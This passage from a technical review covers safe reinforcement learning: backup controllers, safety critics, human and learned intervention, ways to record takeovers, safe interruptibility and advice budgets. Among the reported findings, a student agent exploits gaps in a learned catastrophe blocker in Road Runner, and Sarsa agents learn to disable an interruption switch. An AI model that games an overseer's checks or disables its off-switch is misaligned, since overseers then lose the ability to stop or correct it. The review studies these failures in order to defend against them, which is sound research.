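| two walls | 52.5 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| two thick walls | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

On average, the dynamic method needed 21 takeovers per episode and the ordinary one 90, a reduction of 76 per cent. (Banerjee and colleagues' text gives averages of 24.7 and 124.1, which don't match their table.) The gain is largest where the ordinary backup blocks the student's path. With two thick walls, the ordinary backup kept pushing the freely accelerating vehicle back out of the first opening, and most students trained this way never got past the first wall. In many cases the ordinary method's takeovers became more frequent with training, because the student learned to head straight for the goal and triggered the backup more often.

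Under the dynamic method, the check still simulates only the ordinary backup, so a car that could avoid a crash by swerving but not by braking fails it. Takeovers become rarer because the planner gets the vehicle past the obstacle and the student learns to do the same, not because the check is more permissive.

Banerjee and colleagues' method needs an exact model, as Bastani's does, and much more computation. Their unoptimised program took 0.4 seconds to plan each step. A car at 20 m/s covers 8 metres in that time, so on the road the backup controller would have to act while the planner was still searching.

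### Learned estimates of risk

For some tasks, nobody can write down a model. A robot that takes a carton of milk from a fridge sees only camera images, and it would be hard to write equations that predict when the carton will tip over. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses examples of accidents to learn when the backup controller should take over.

They train a neural network, the *safety critic*, to estimate the risk of an action. Let c be 1 if the current state breaks a limit and 0 otherwise. The estimate moves towards

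Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

This is the discounted probability of an accident. If the estimate for the student's action is above a threshold ε, a *recovery policy* acts instead. This is a second learner, trained only to lower the estimated risk. In the formula, a′ is the whole system's next action, whether the student or the recovery policy chooses it. The critic therefore estimates much the same thing as Bastani's simulation: whether the machine will stay safe if the student acts now and a backup can take over afterwards.

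The discount factor and the threshold determine how early the recovery policy can act. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.3, an accident that is certain to happen in 11 steps has an estimated risk of 0.31, so the recovery policy takes over. At 12 steps the estimate is 0.28, and the student keeps control. If the last chance to brake comes 15 steps before the crash, the recovery policy takes over too late, even with a perfect critic. A lower threshold would fix that, but it would also stop the student from taking actions with a small risk in the near future.

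Before the student starts, the critic and the recovery policy both train on recorded data that must include accidents. The records can come from earlier tasks or from demonstrations under human supervision. For example, an engineer could drive the car slowly into a foam wall. Both keep learning once the student is active, but if the critic fails to predict an accident, the accident has to happen before the critic can use it to improve its estimates.

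Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods on six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. They report a trade-off between task successes and accidents 2 to 20 times better than that of the next best method in simulation, and 3 times better on the robot. This is strong evidence that a separate recovery policy helps, but the method only reduces accidents during training, and these ratios don't show how many remained.

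In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) instead base the trigger on how much riskier the student's action is than the backup's. They measure this with an *advantage*, the difference between the value of one action and the value of what another policy would do in the same state. Suppose the car skids on gravel, and the chance of a crash is 30 per cent if it coasts and 29 per cent if the backup brakes. Recovery RL with a threshold of 10 per cent would take over, but an advantage rule with a threshold of 5 percentage points would not, because braking lowers the risk by only 1 percentage point.

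Wagener and colleagues' method, SAILR, treats the interventions as part of the student's environment. This creates a substitute problem with no separate safety constraint, so any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can work on it. They give a guarantee for the trained student's performance and safety if the intervention rule belongs to a class they call admissible and the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy for the substitute problem.

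The intervention rule keeps the system safe with high probability during training, but afterward safety also depends on how well the student has learned. This is hard to check with neural networks, because nobody knows the best possible return in a complicated task. A student that stopped improving early could therefore be much less safe on its own than the guarantee suggests.

### A person who blocks dangerous actions

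People can often recognise a dangerous action even when they can't define one. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person decide when to override students that were learning three Atari games. One of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the student was about to cause what the team had defined as a catastrophe, the researcher replaced its action with a safe one. The team then trained a neural network, the *Blocker*, to imitate these decisions, and it supervised another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

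The Blocker scores each action and blocks those that score above a threshold. Saunders and colleagues started with a very low threshold, which blocked many harmless actions, and raised it until the student could learn the game. They accepted needless interventions to avoid letting catastrophic actions through.

They also chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. In *Pong*, the student's paddle must not enter a zone at the bottom of the screen, and it can always turn back just before the edge. A person supervising the car would have a harder job, because the last chance to brake comes 40 metres before the wall. The supervisor in *Pong* took 0.8 seconds on average to judge each observation, and a car at 20 m/s travels 16 metres in that time.

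The system prevented every catastrophe in *Pong* and in *Space Invaders*, where the student must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and the student still played well. Without supervision, students caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The *Pong* Blocker also worked on other students, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

Removing the backup controller was not safe, however. A student in *Pong* continued to attempt a catastrophe about once in 100 episodes, even after it mastered the game. The attempts became rarer only when the researchers stopped training it. They conclude that the student kept forgetting to avoid the catastrophe zone because it hardly ever received a penalty there any more.

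In *Road Runner* the method did not prevent every catastrophe. The student controls a bird that must not die on the first level, and most deaths happen when a coyote catches it. But dying at the right moment lets the student replay part of that level, where it earns more points than on the second. An early Blocker prevented most deaths until, after 16 million frames, the student learned to wait for the coyote in the top right corner of the screen. The Blocker had probably been trained on too few examples of this position to recognise the danger. The death rate rose almost to that of a student without supervision.

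The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames. The new version reduced deaths to 1 in 10,000 frames, compared with 1 in 200 without supervision. The early failure shows a danger for any learned trigger. If an unsafe action earns more reward, a student that explores for long enough is likely to find the cases the trigger misses, and it will then learn to repeat the action in them. A low error rate on recorded data does not protect against this, because the student changes which states the trigger must classify.

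The amount of human work also limits the method. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations for every catastrophe the student attempts, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In *Pong*, this came to 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The total was this low only because an untrained student attempts catastrophes so often. After the student had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Supervising a student long enough to find all the ledges it could fall from in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms, would take at least a year.

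*UniIntervene++* (October 2026) moves more of this work to a learned intervention agent, which decides when to take over from the student controlling a robot, which corrective action to use and when to return control. The agent trains alongside the student, while a person remains ready to step in as a last safeguard.

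## What the student should learn from a takeover

In a takeover, the student proposes one action and the machine carries out another in the same state. The system has to store one or both actions, and it can also change the associated reward. These choices affect whether the student learns to avoid the danger or keeps relying on the teacher.

### Four ways to record a takeover

The car is 45 metres from the wall, moving at 20 m/s, and the system makes a decision every half second. The student proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². The teacher instead brakes at 5 m/s² until the car stops, four seconds later and 5 metres short of the wall. From the takeover onwards the run scores −9, losing four points for time and five for the gap. If the car had accelerated for half a second, it would have hit the wall even with full braking afterwards, and the score would have been about −103.

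Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four ways to record such a step, which they call "naive", "adaption penalty", "safe action" and "both". The penalty can be a constant or grow with the size of the correction. The table uses the squared difference between the two accelerations, (2 + 5)² = 49 points, and a discount factor of 1:

| What the system stores | Estimate for accelerating moves towards | Estimate for braking moves towards |
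|---|---|---|
| Student's action, actual reward (naive) | −9 | no change |
| Student's action, reward minus a penalty (adaption penalty) | −58 | no change |
| Teacher's action, actual reward (safe action) | no change | −9 |
| Teacher's action, and student's action with the penalty (both) | −58 | −9 |

With the naive record, accelerating looks as good as braking. That is correct while the teacher is present, because the car brakes whichever action the student proposes, but it is wrong by 94 points once the teacher is gone.

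Real-DRL uses the safe-action record, which contains only what really happened to the car. But this record doesn't change the student's estimate for accelerating. If practice on the open track had set that estimate at −5, the student would still prefer accelerating to braking and would propose accelerating again next time.

The penalty ranks the two actions correctly after a single takeover. But it measures how much the teacher changed the action, not how much damage the student's action would have done, so the student also loses points when a takeover is needless. Suppose the teacher underestimates the brakes and takes over at 80 metres, while the student is only coasting. If the teacher brakes at 2.5 m/s², the student loses 6.25 points for a harmless choice. It then learns the teacher's excessive caution as well as the real danger.

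### A benchmark of the four records

Krasowski and colleagues compared the records on two simulated tasks. In one, the student had to balance a pendulum upright. In the other, it had to hold a drone that moves only in a vertical plane at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They used five learning algorithms and trained each configuration ten times. Three of the algorithms are off-policy (DQN, TD3 and SAC), and two are versions of an on-policy method, *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), one for continuous actions and one for a fixed list of actions.

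They also varied how the teacher changes an unsafe action. *Action replacement* substitutes a different action, either a random safe one or one chosen by a fail-safe controller. *Action projection* substitutes the safe action closest to the student's. All the protected students stayed safe, but continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC without protection broke the drone's safety limits about 95 per cent of the time, even after training.

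Averaged over the five algorithms, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and it even beat the average of the unprotected students. The separate results for the drone are less uniform. The table shows tests after training with random safe replacements, and with the teacher still active. Each cell gives the reward, where values closer to zero are better, and the intervention rate:

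| Record | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −0.39, 23% | −0.13, 2% | −0.19, 12% | −0.15, 5% |
| Adaption penalty | −0.28, 10% | −0.11, 0% | −0.21, 13% | −0.15, 5% |
| Safe action | −0.43, 86% | −0.42, 82% | −0.18, 7% | −0.15, 5% |
| Both | −0.36, 41% | −0.38, 32% | −0.21, 6% | −0.16, 5% |

Nearly all of the difference comes from PPO. With TD3, a descendant of the algorithm that Real-DRL used on its robots, the safe-action record did slightly better than the penalty, but the gap was smaller than the variation between runs. With SAC, the choice of record made no difference. DQN scored between −0.05 and −0.07 with every record.

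Krasowski and colleagues conclude that the safe-action record hurts action replacement but helps action projection, which changes the student's action less. Their tests after training support the claim about projection only for off-policy algorithms. With projection, the three off-policy methods average −0.15 with the safe-action record and −0.18 with the naive one, while the two versions of PPO average −0.44 with the safe-action record and about −0.33 with the naive one. On the pendulum, most combinations did about equally well, but continuous PPO with projection and the safe-action record needed intervention in 76 per cent of steps. Krasowski and colleagues recommend the penalty where possible, and the safe-action record only with off-policy methods. They also warn that a student might exploit the penalty in other tasks.

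In their benchmark, Krasowski and colleagues did not test the combination that matters most for a backup controller, the safe-action record with the fail-safe controller. They left it out because the fail-safe controller can choose actions that are missing from the discrete algorithms' lists. The "teacher's actions" in the table are therefore random safe actions, from which a student can learn little about how to recover. With the fail-safe controller, they compared only the naive record and the penalty. The penalty cut the intervention rate from 41 to 1 per cent for discrete PPO and from 17 to 4 per cent for SAC. It also improved the reward for both, but continuous PPO's reward fell slightly, from −0.27 to −0.31.

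### Why PPO cannot simply use the teacher's actions

An on-policy method like PPO compares the result of each action with the current policy's average result in the same state. It makes actions that did better than average more likely and the others less likely. The comparison works only if the recorded actions came from that policy.

Suppose the student at 45 metres accelerates with probability 0.9 and brakes with probability 0.1. Without a teacher, its average score is 0.9 × (−103) + 0.1 × (−9) = −93.6. Braking scores 84.6 points above that average, so the update pushes strongly towards braking. If a teacher overrides every attempt to accelerate and the system stores the teacher's action, every record contains braking and a score of −9. The average is then also −9, so the update has no effect and the student keeps proposing to accelerate nine times out of ten. This probably explains much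 of the intervention rate above 80 per cent in the PPO columns.

The naive record has the same defect in this example, because both actions score −9. It did better in the benchmark, perhaps because the replacement there was a random safe action. Such an action is usually worse than a good choice by the student, which gives the student some reason to avoid takeovers. With the penalty, accelerating scores −58 and the average is −53.1, so braking is 44.1 points better than average and the student learns to brake.

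*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) says that on-policy methods must store the student's own action, while off-policy methods can store either the student's or the teacher's. An on-policy method could use records of the teacher's actions only if it weighted them by how likely the student was to choose the same actions.

Off-policy methods have a different problem: they can greatly overestimate the value of actions the backup controller doesn't take. The controller visits only a narrow band of states and usually takes the same action each time it visits one, so a neural network has to estimate the values of the other actions without data. Suppose the training data include the car braking at 45 metres but never coasting, and the network estimates that coasting is worth −2. In fact, coasting for half a second makes a crash unavoidable. Q-learning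 uses the highest estimated action value as the value of a state, so it values reaching 45 metres at 20 m/s at −2 instead of −9. The student's own coasting step from 55 to 45 metres then appears to be worth −2.5 instead of −9.5. The error has spread to a part of the track where the student is in control, and it makes a fast approach look better than it is.

A student with a reliable teacher never gets to test the guess. The "both" record addresses this because the 25-point penalty moves the estimate for coasting towards −34 as soon as the student proposes coasting and the teacher brakes at 5 m/s².

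### When interruptions change what the student wants to do

Takeovers can also distort the values of the states that lead to them. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 1 point for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If each trip counts as one decision, going outside earns 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors and sort, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

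Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Q-learning rates the next state by its best action. *Sarsa*, a similar method, uses the action a′ that the machine actually takes next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

If the teacher chooses a′, its choice affects the value Sarsa learns for the student's preceding action. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this can permanently change what Sarsa learns. In their example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 chooses between two routes. One earns 0.9 points at every step and is worth 1.8 in total. The other earns 1 point at every step and is worth 2 without interference, but it passes through a state where a person may force the agent to take an action that earns nothing. If the person does so at least half the time, that route is worth less than 1.75, and Sarsa learns to take the route worth 1.8.

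An agent is *safely interruptible* if it eventually learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions. Sarsa becomes so if its update replaces the teacher's chosen action a′ with one drawn from the student's own policy. In the car example, such a student would not give up fast approaches merely because an overcautious teacher kept interrupting them.

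The conditions are hard to meet on a machine that can break. There must be finitely many states, and the agent must be able to get from any of them to any other, which a wrecked car cannot do. Rewards must be bounded, and the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state indefinitely. A teacher that always intervenes prevents this, so Orseau and Armstrong make the interruption fail at random. In one of their schemes, it can take effect with probability 1 − 1/√n on the nth visit to a state. This probability reaches 90 per cent by the hundredth visit, but by then the teacher will have failed to act about 19 times. Those failures are tolerable for a robot in the rain, but a car in front of a wall needs a backup controller that never fails, and the proof doesn't apply to one.

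Orseau and Armstrong attribute the difference between the two methods to off-policy versus on-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this distinction does not fully explain the difference. A version of Sarsa that draws the next action from the student's policy is still on-policy in the relevant sense, yet it converges to the same values as Q-learning. The result depends on which action the update records and which action it assumes will come next.

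In their analysis, Q-learning learns the best policy for the machine without a teacher if it stores the action the machine carried out and still gets to try everything. If it stores the student's proposal instead, the teacher becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning learns the best policy for the machine and teacher together, provided the teacher's response depends only on the state and the student's choice in it. Storing the proposal, the naive record, is therefore reasonable if the teacher will stay for good but misleading if it will leave.

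Ignoring interventions has a disadvantage too. Langlois and Everitt tested the methods in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent could disable a switch that sometimes stopped it. In the other, it could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning left the switch alone but drank the whisky, because it ignored both kinds of change to its actions. Ordinary Sarsa disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

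### Learning by copying the correction

Besides learning from rewards, the student can treat the teacher's action as correct and copy it, as Clouse and Utgoff's learner did.

Demonstrations recorded in advance do not cover the states that a student reaches through its own mistakes, so one mistake is likely to lead to another. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the length of the run. DAgger, which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011, reduces this problem by collecting examples in the states the student reaches. The student first learns from demonstrations and then controls the run, while the teacher records what it would have done in each state. The program adds these records to all the earlier examples, trains the student again and repeats the process. If the teacher can correct mistakes quickly, the error grows only in proportion to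 the length of the run.

DAgger lets the student act on its own mistakes, which makes it unsuitable for a real car near a wall. SafeDAgger, by Jiakai Zhang and Kyunghyun Cho, adds a second network that predicts when the student's action will differ too much from the teacher's. The teacher drives in those situations, and only those situations go into the training set. This requires fewer answers from the teacher, but safety depends on a learned prediction, which can be wrong in unfamiliar states.

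A student that only copies is also limited by its teacher. A controller that can only brake would teach the car to stop, but not how to approach the wall quickly. Copying makes more sense when the teacher is a person who can drive well.

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) presents a method of this kind, HACO. A person supervises a simulated car while it learns, taking over when necessary, and the student learns from these interventions and partial demonstrations. A constraint keeps the student from relying too much on the person and reduces how often the person takes over. In the driving tests, HACO learned quickly and was safer during training than the reinforcement-learning and imitation methods it was compared with.

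However, the trained cars were too cautious, tending to drive slowly and often giving way at junctions. The paper attributes this to people usually slowing a car down to rescue it, which gives the student many examples of slowing down. Real-DRL's cart-pole test could not reveal this danger. A rescue shows how to get out of trouble, and a student that treats it as an example of good driving will also copy its caution.

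*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) also trains the student without a reward from the environment, but it uses the student's rejected action as well. It assigns high values to the person's actions and low values to the actions the student was taking when the person stepped in. Ordinary value updates then spread these labels to the steps where nobody intervened.

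This example uses labels of 1 and −1, a discount factor of 0.9 and no other reward. The person brakes at 45 metres when the student wants to accelerate, so braking there gets 1 and accelerating gets −1. The student's earlier step from 55 to 45 metres has no label, but the labels at 45 metres affect its value. If the student would still accelerate at 45 metres, the update moves the earlier step's value towards −0.9. Once the student has learned to brake there, the update moves it towards 0.9. The earlier step is therefore penalised only while the student would still accelerate at 45 metres, which could make the student less timid than one that learns to avoid every state where a person has intervened.

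Peng and colleagues tested the method with people using several kinds of control device, on tasks with continuous and discrete actions. One task was driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The method needs only small changes to existing reinforcement-learning algorithms.

Human takeovers can put the low label on the wrong action, a problem that a computed backup does not share. Because a person takes time to react, a takeover at 45 metres may be a response to what the student did many metres earlier, but the low label goes to the student's action at 45 metres. The person must also keep watching when nothing goes wrong, so a falling takeover rate does not mean that supervision takes less time.

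### What happens when the teacher is gone

A student can perform perfectly while a teacher corrects it, then fail when the teacher is removed. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested this using a *safety filter* as the teacher, which checks every command and makes the smallest change that it predicts will keep the machine safe. The student was a PPO controller for a small four-rotor drone, which had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The reward depended on how closely the drone followed the path, with a maximum return of 250.

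The path went slightly beyond the position limits, so the drone could not follow it perfectly without breaking them. As with the car approaching the wall, the reward encourages the student to move towards the edge of the safe set.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained some students without the filter, with or without a penalty for breaking limits. They trained others behind it, with a penalty equal to a weight times the squared size of the correction. They trained each version five times and tested it in simulation from 100 starting points, with the filter on and then off:

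| How the student trained | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The student trained with a penalty weight of 1 performed best of all the students with the filter, but was almost useless without it. When the penalty is small, the student is penalized only slightly for a wild command that the filter corrects into a good one, so training does little to teach it the good command. With a weight of 10, removing the filter no longer lowered the average return, although returns without the filter varied widely, with a standard deviation of 50.

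The drone could earn a high return and still be unsafe. Larger penalties made violations less frequent, but every version broke the limits when the filter was off, even those with the largest penalties. The student had learned from the penalty to fly without help, but not to stay inside the limits. This is a strong reason not to treat a high return or a low intervention rate as evidence that a teacher can leave.

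Other students have done better on their own, including Real-DRL's on the cart-pole and Phan and colleagues' on the rover. Real-DRL's student trained on the teacher's actions, which may have helped. But safety and reward conflict less on the cart-pole than on the drone's path, so the comparison does not show that the teacher's data made the difference. A better test would be to train an off-policy student on the drone with each of the four records and then switch the filter off.

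A penalty can also lose its effect once takeovers become rare, as happened with Saunders and colleagues' student in *Pong*. A separate buffer for takeovers could keep the penalised examples in training. Real-DRL has such a buffer for the teacher's actions, but a buffer for penalties would also have to include the student's rejected proposals.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude instead that the filter should be kept, in which case training with it has clear advantages. During training with the filter, the drone broke the limits in 0.22 per cent of steps, compared with 82.8 per cent for the student that trained with neither filter nor penalty. A student trained without the filter may also keep giving commands that the filter has to correct, so that the machine swings back and forth between the commands and the corrections. Training with the filter and a penalty weight of 1 cut the measure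 of how abruptly the commands changed from 16.4 to 7.5.

Students trained in a simulator then flew a real drone, five times each, with the filter on. The student trained behind the filter with a penalty weight of 1 scored 316.1 out of 375. The student trained with neither filter nor penalty scored 263.5, and one trained with only a penalty for breaking limits scored 311.7. The penalty alone therefore produced most of the improvement on the real drone, although the student trained that way broke the limits more than twice as often in the simulator.

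Later work has developed the case for a permanent filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) sends every action through the filter during and after training, so the learning algorithm only has to optimise performance. The paper responds to the common view that hard safety limits must make the final policy worse. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies the same approach to robots competing in a touchdown game. When a learned safety critic rejects the student's action, the filter searches for the closest action that the critic accepts, and uses a learned fallback policy if it finds none. Because the student experiences the consequences of each correction, it learns tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections.

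In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a student learned to plan the path of a drifting car. The filter changed the student's plans heavily at first and made fewer corrections later, while the average reward rose faster than without the filter. The decline in corrections is a good sign if the filter stays in place. As the drone results show, only a test with the filter off would reveal whether the student could drive safely on its own.

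A permanent filter also has to run on the machine for as long as the machine is in use. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' simulation, training took 2.3 milliseconds per step without a filter or penalty, and 11.6 milliseconds behind the filter with a penalty weight of 1. The longer step still fits within the drone's 20-millisecond control period, but a slower onboard computer could exceed it.

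## Choosing when to advise if advice is limited

A safety filter has to check every action because one unchecked action can wreck the machine, but a teacher can stay silent most of the time because missing a good moment to advise only slows the student's learning. That matters when the teacher is a person with limited patience or a program on a slow radio link. Researchers model this limit as an *advice budget*, a fixed number of actions that the teacher may supply. Advice does not guarantee safety, because the student explores alone whenever the teacher is silent.

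### Four ways to spend a budget

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, had a trained program advise another program that was starting to learn the same task. The two had to share a list of actions, but they could use different learning methods and describe the state differently. The student carried out the advised action and learned from the result as it would from any exploratory step. The paper compares four rules for choosing the moment:

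- *Early advising* gives advice at every step until the budget is gone.
- *Importance advising* saves it for states in which the choice of action matters a great deal.
- *Mistake correcting* requires the student to announce its action. The teacher advises only if the state is important and it would act differently.
- *Predictive advising* does the same without the announcement. The teacher predicts the student's action from what the student did in the previous episode.

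The importance of a state is the gap between the teacher's highest and lowest action values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose the teacher in the car example has learned to hold its speed until it has 5 metres more than it needs to stop, and then to brake fully. The table shows what each action is worth at 20 m/s if the car takes it for half a second and then follows the teacher's policy:

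| Distance to the wall | Accelerate | Hold speed | Brake | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 m | −11.4 | −11.5 | −11.9 | 0.5 |
| 45 m | −103 | −103 | −9 | 94 |
| 30 m | −101.6 | −101.7 | −102 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 10, the teacher would advise only at 45 metres. Importance is low at 95 metres because no action does harm there, and at 30 metres because no action helps. Importance is therefore a reasonable guide to where advice is useful, but a low value does not mean the car is safe.

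Torrey and Taylor tested the rules in *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. Over 1,000 training games, the teacher could give advice 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. Some students described the maze with 16 simple features and eventually scored about 2,600 points per game. Others used 7 carefully designed features and reached about 3,800. When teacher and student both used the 16 features, all four rules sped up learning. When both used the 7 features, early advising made no significant difference, but the other three rules helped. Mistake correcting was at least as good as any other rule in both cases. A 16-feature teacher could also speed up learning for a 7-feature student, but only with the two rules that target mistakes. The student then outscored the teacher.

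The gains were smaller in *Mountain Car*, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With a budget of 100, importance advising and mistake correcting had slight advantages. The teacher predicted the student's action correctly only about half the time, and predictive advising no longer performed best.

For each pair of teacher and student, Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds and reported the best result. This favours the three rules that have a threshold over early advising, which has none. The finding that correcting mistakes works better than importance advising is more reliable, because both rules had their thresholds chosen in this way.

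### Who starts the exchange

These rules require the teacher to watch the student at every step until the budget runs out. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) objects that people find constant monitoring tiring and do not always pay attention. *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) adds that importance advising ignores what the student already knows, so the teacher can waste advice on states the student has mastered.

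Da Silva and colleagues therefore let the student ask for advice when it is uncertain. Their student is a neural network with several output *heads*, each of which estimates the value of every action. The heads' estimates differ in unfamiliar states and converge as the student gains experience. They measure uncertainty as the variance of these estimates for each action, averaged over the actions. Suppose a student has five heads and a state has two actions. All five heads give the first action the same value, but three give the second a value of 0 and two give it a value of 1. The variances are 0 and 0.24, so the uncertainty is 0.12. One of the paper's tests used a threshold of 0.11, so this student would ask for advice.

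That test used a small grid with holes, a perfect demonstrator and a budget of 700 steps. The student that asked did as well as one that received importance advising, and used less advice. In *Pong* it did better than students with importance advising, advice at random moments or no advice, and it stopped asking well before the budget ran out. The *Pong* result is less certain because it comes from 20 runs and the plots show only 60 per cent confidence intervals.

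In *Pac-Man*, Amir and colleagues found that teachers chose better moments for advice than students did. Students averaged 3,056 points after 200 games with a teacher that corrected important mistakes, and 2,688 under the next best rule. But the teacher had to examine about 72,000 states before it used up its advice budget. It had to examine at most about 6,400 under the rules that let the student decide when to ask.

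A joint rule gave students the same benefit with somewhat less attention from the teacher. The student called the teacher when it judged a state important from its own values, and the teacher decided whether to correct the student. The teacher examined 11 per cent fewer states, although the teaching lasted for 140 games instead of 90. The saving depended on how good the student's values already were, growing from about 7,700 states after 100 games of practice alone to about 92,000 after 300.

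Amir and colleagues found that calling the teacher when the agent was uncertain worked worse than calling at random. They used Clouse's rule, in which the agent asks for advice when its action values are close together, and the agent mostly asked in states too unimportant for advice. This does not contradict the results of Da Silva and colleagues, who measured uncertainty differently. Amir and colleagues expect uncertainty to be a better guide in tasks where the agent can undo its mistakes, such as mapping new territory.

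### Learning when to advise

Someone has to choose the thresholds in all these rules. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) instead treat how to spend the advice budget as a separate reinforcement-learning problem. Their teacher learns how to distribute its advice and does not need to know the student's next action. They give the example of a program that offers hints to a person playing a game, who would not announce each move beforehand.

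*Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues, 2019) also drops the fixed roles. Two agents learn a shared task, and each learns when to ask, when to advise and what to recommend. Each agent's reward for teaching depends on the other's learning progress. The pairs learned faster than with earlier teaching methods and coordinated in tasks where those methods failed. However, the algorithm improves the advising policies over many rounds, and in each round both agents start learning the task from scratch. In a simulator this only takes time, but on a real machine it would repeat the most dangerous part of training in every round.

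A student can also reuse old advice. In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the student builds a model of the teacher from the advice it has received. It then decides, based on its uncertainty, whether to ask the teacher, use the model or follow its own policy.

### Correcting a language model in the middle of a task

The question of when to advise also arises for language models that complete tasks in several steps, such as finding and buying a product in a web shop. *UOPD* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model, the student, with the help of a larger one, the teacher. In the standard method, *on-policy distillation*, the student acts alone and the teacher rates each *token* (a word or part of a word) that the student writes. The student learns to write fewer tokens to which the teacher gives a low probability. But a bad early step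 can still spoil the rest of the attempt, and the teacher never shows the student what it should have done instead.

UOPD lets the teacher replace some of the student's steps. The student first writes a response a, which contains its reasoning and an action. The teacher then computes

u = −log p(a) / n

where p(a) is the probability that the teacher would have written the same response, given everything that has happened so far, and n is the number of tokens. A high u means that the teacher has little confidence in the response. If u exceeds a threshold, the system executes a response written by the teacher, and the student learns to imitate it. The threshold follows from a target rate: at 30 per cent, it is the value that 30 per cent of recent responses exceed. For the larger of the two students in the main tests, the target fell from 30 to 5 per cent during training. Although the teacher's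 action replaces the student's, the purpose is faster learning, so this is advice and not a safety takeover.

The paper's theorem concerns the expected return J of an attempt:

J(with help) − J(student alone) = E[ Σ ( Q(h, a_T) − Q(h, a_S) ) ]

The sum is over the steps at which the teacher intervenes, where a_T is the teacher's action, a_S is the student's, and h is the history. Q is the expected return if the student continues alone afterwards. If each correction raises the expected return by at least g on average, the total gain is at least g times the expected number of interventions. For example, four interventions that each add 5 percentage points to the chance of success raise it by 20 points.

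The theorem assumes that corrections help on average, which Zhang and colleagues call "average recoverability". A correct action can fail to help if the student immediately undoes it. For example, if the teacher brakes for half a second at 45 metres and 20 m/s, and the student then accelerates for half a second, the car can no longer stop in time to avoid the crash. The theorem also covers only attempts in which the teacher helps, not how well the student will do alone after training.

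To check whether corrections help, Zhang and colleagues let the teacher replace one step in each of 93 simulated household tasks, without training the student. The student completed 13 tasks alone, 15 when the teacher replaced a random step, and 24 when the teacher replaced the first step in which the student had low confidence. Part of this advantage may come from timing, since the first low-confidence step probably tends to come earlier than a random one, which leaves the student more steps to finish the task.

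The training results support the rule more directly. The table shows the larger student, tested without the teacher on household tasks in unfamiliar settings and on web shopping, where the score also gives credit for partly suitable products:

| Training | Household success | Shopping score | Shopping success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 85.3% | 77.5 | 66.9% |
| UOPD, target rate 30% falling to 5% | 88.8% | 82.4 | 69.3% |
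| Same rate, random steps | 83.8% | 77.3 | 64.6% |
| UOPD, target rate 50% falling to 30% | 86.6% | 69.9 | 59.4% |
| Student imitates the correction, but its own action goes ahead | 84.3% | 77.6 | 69.0% |

Help at random steps was no better than none, and too much help made the student worse at shopping. The smaller student gained more from UOPD, and its shopping score rose from 66.3 to 76.8. These are averages over three evaluations and do not show how much the results would vary if the researchers retrained the students. UOPD reduces how often the teacher intervenes, but the teacher still has to process every response, and training took 12 to 15 per cent longer than standard distillation.

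### Does advice make exploration safer?

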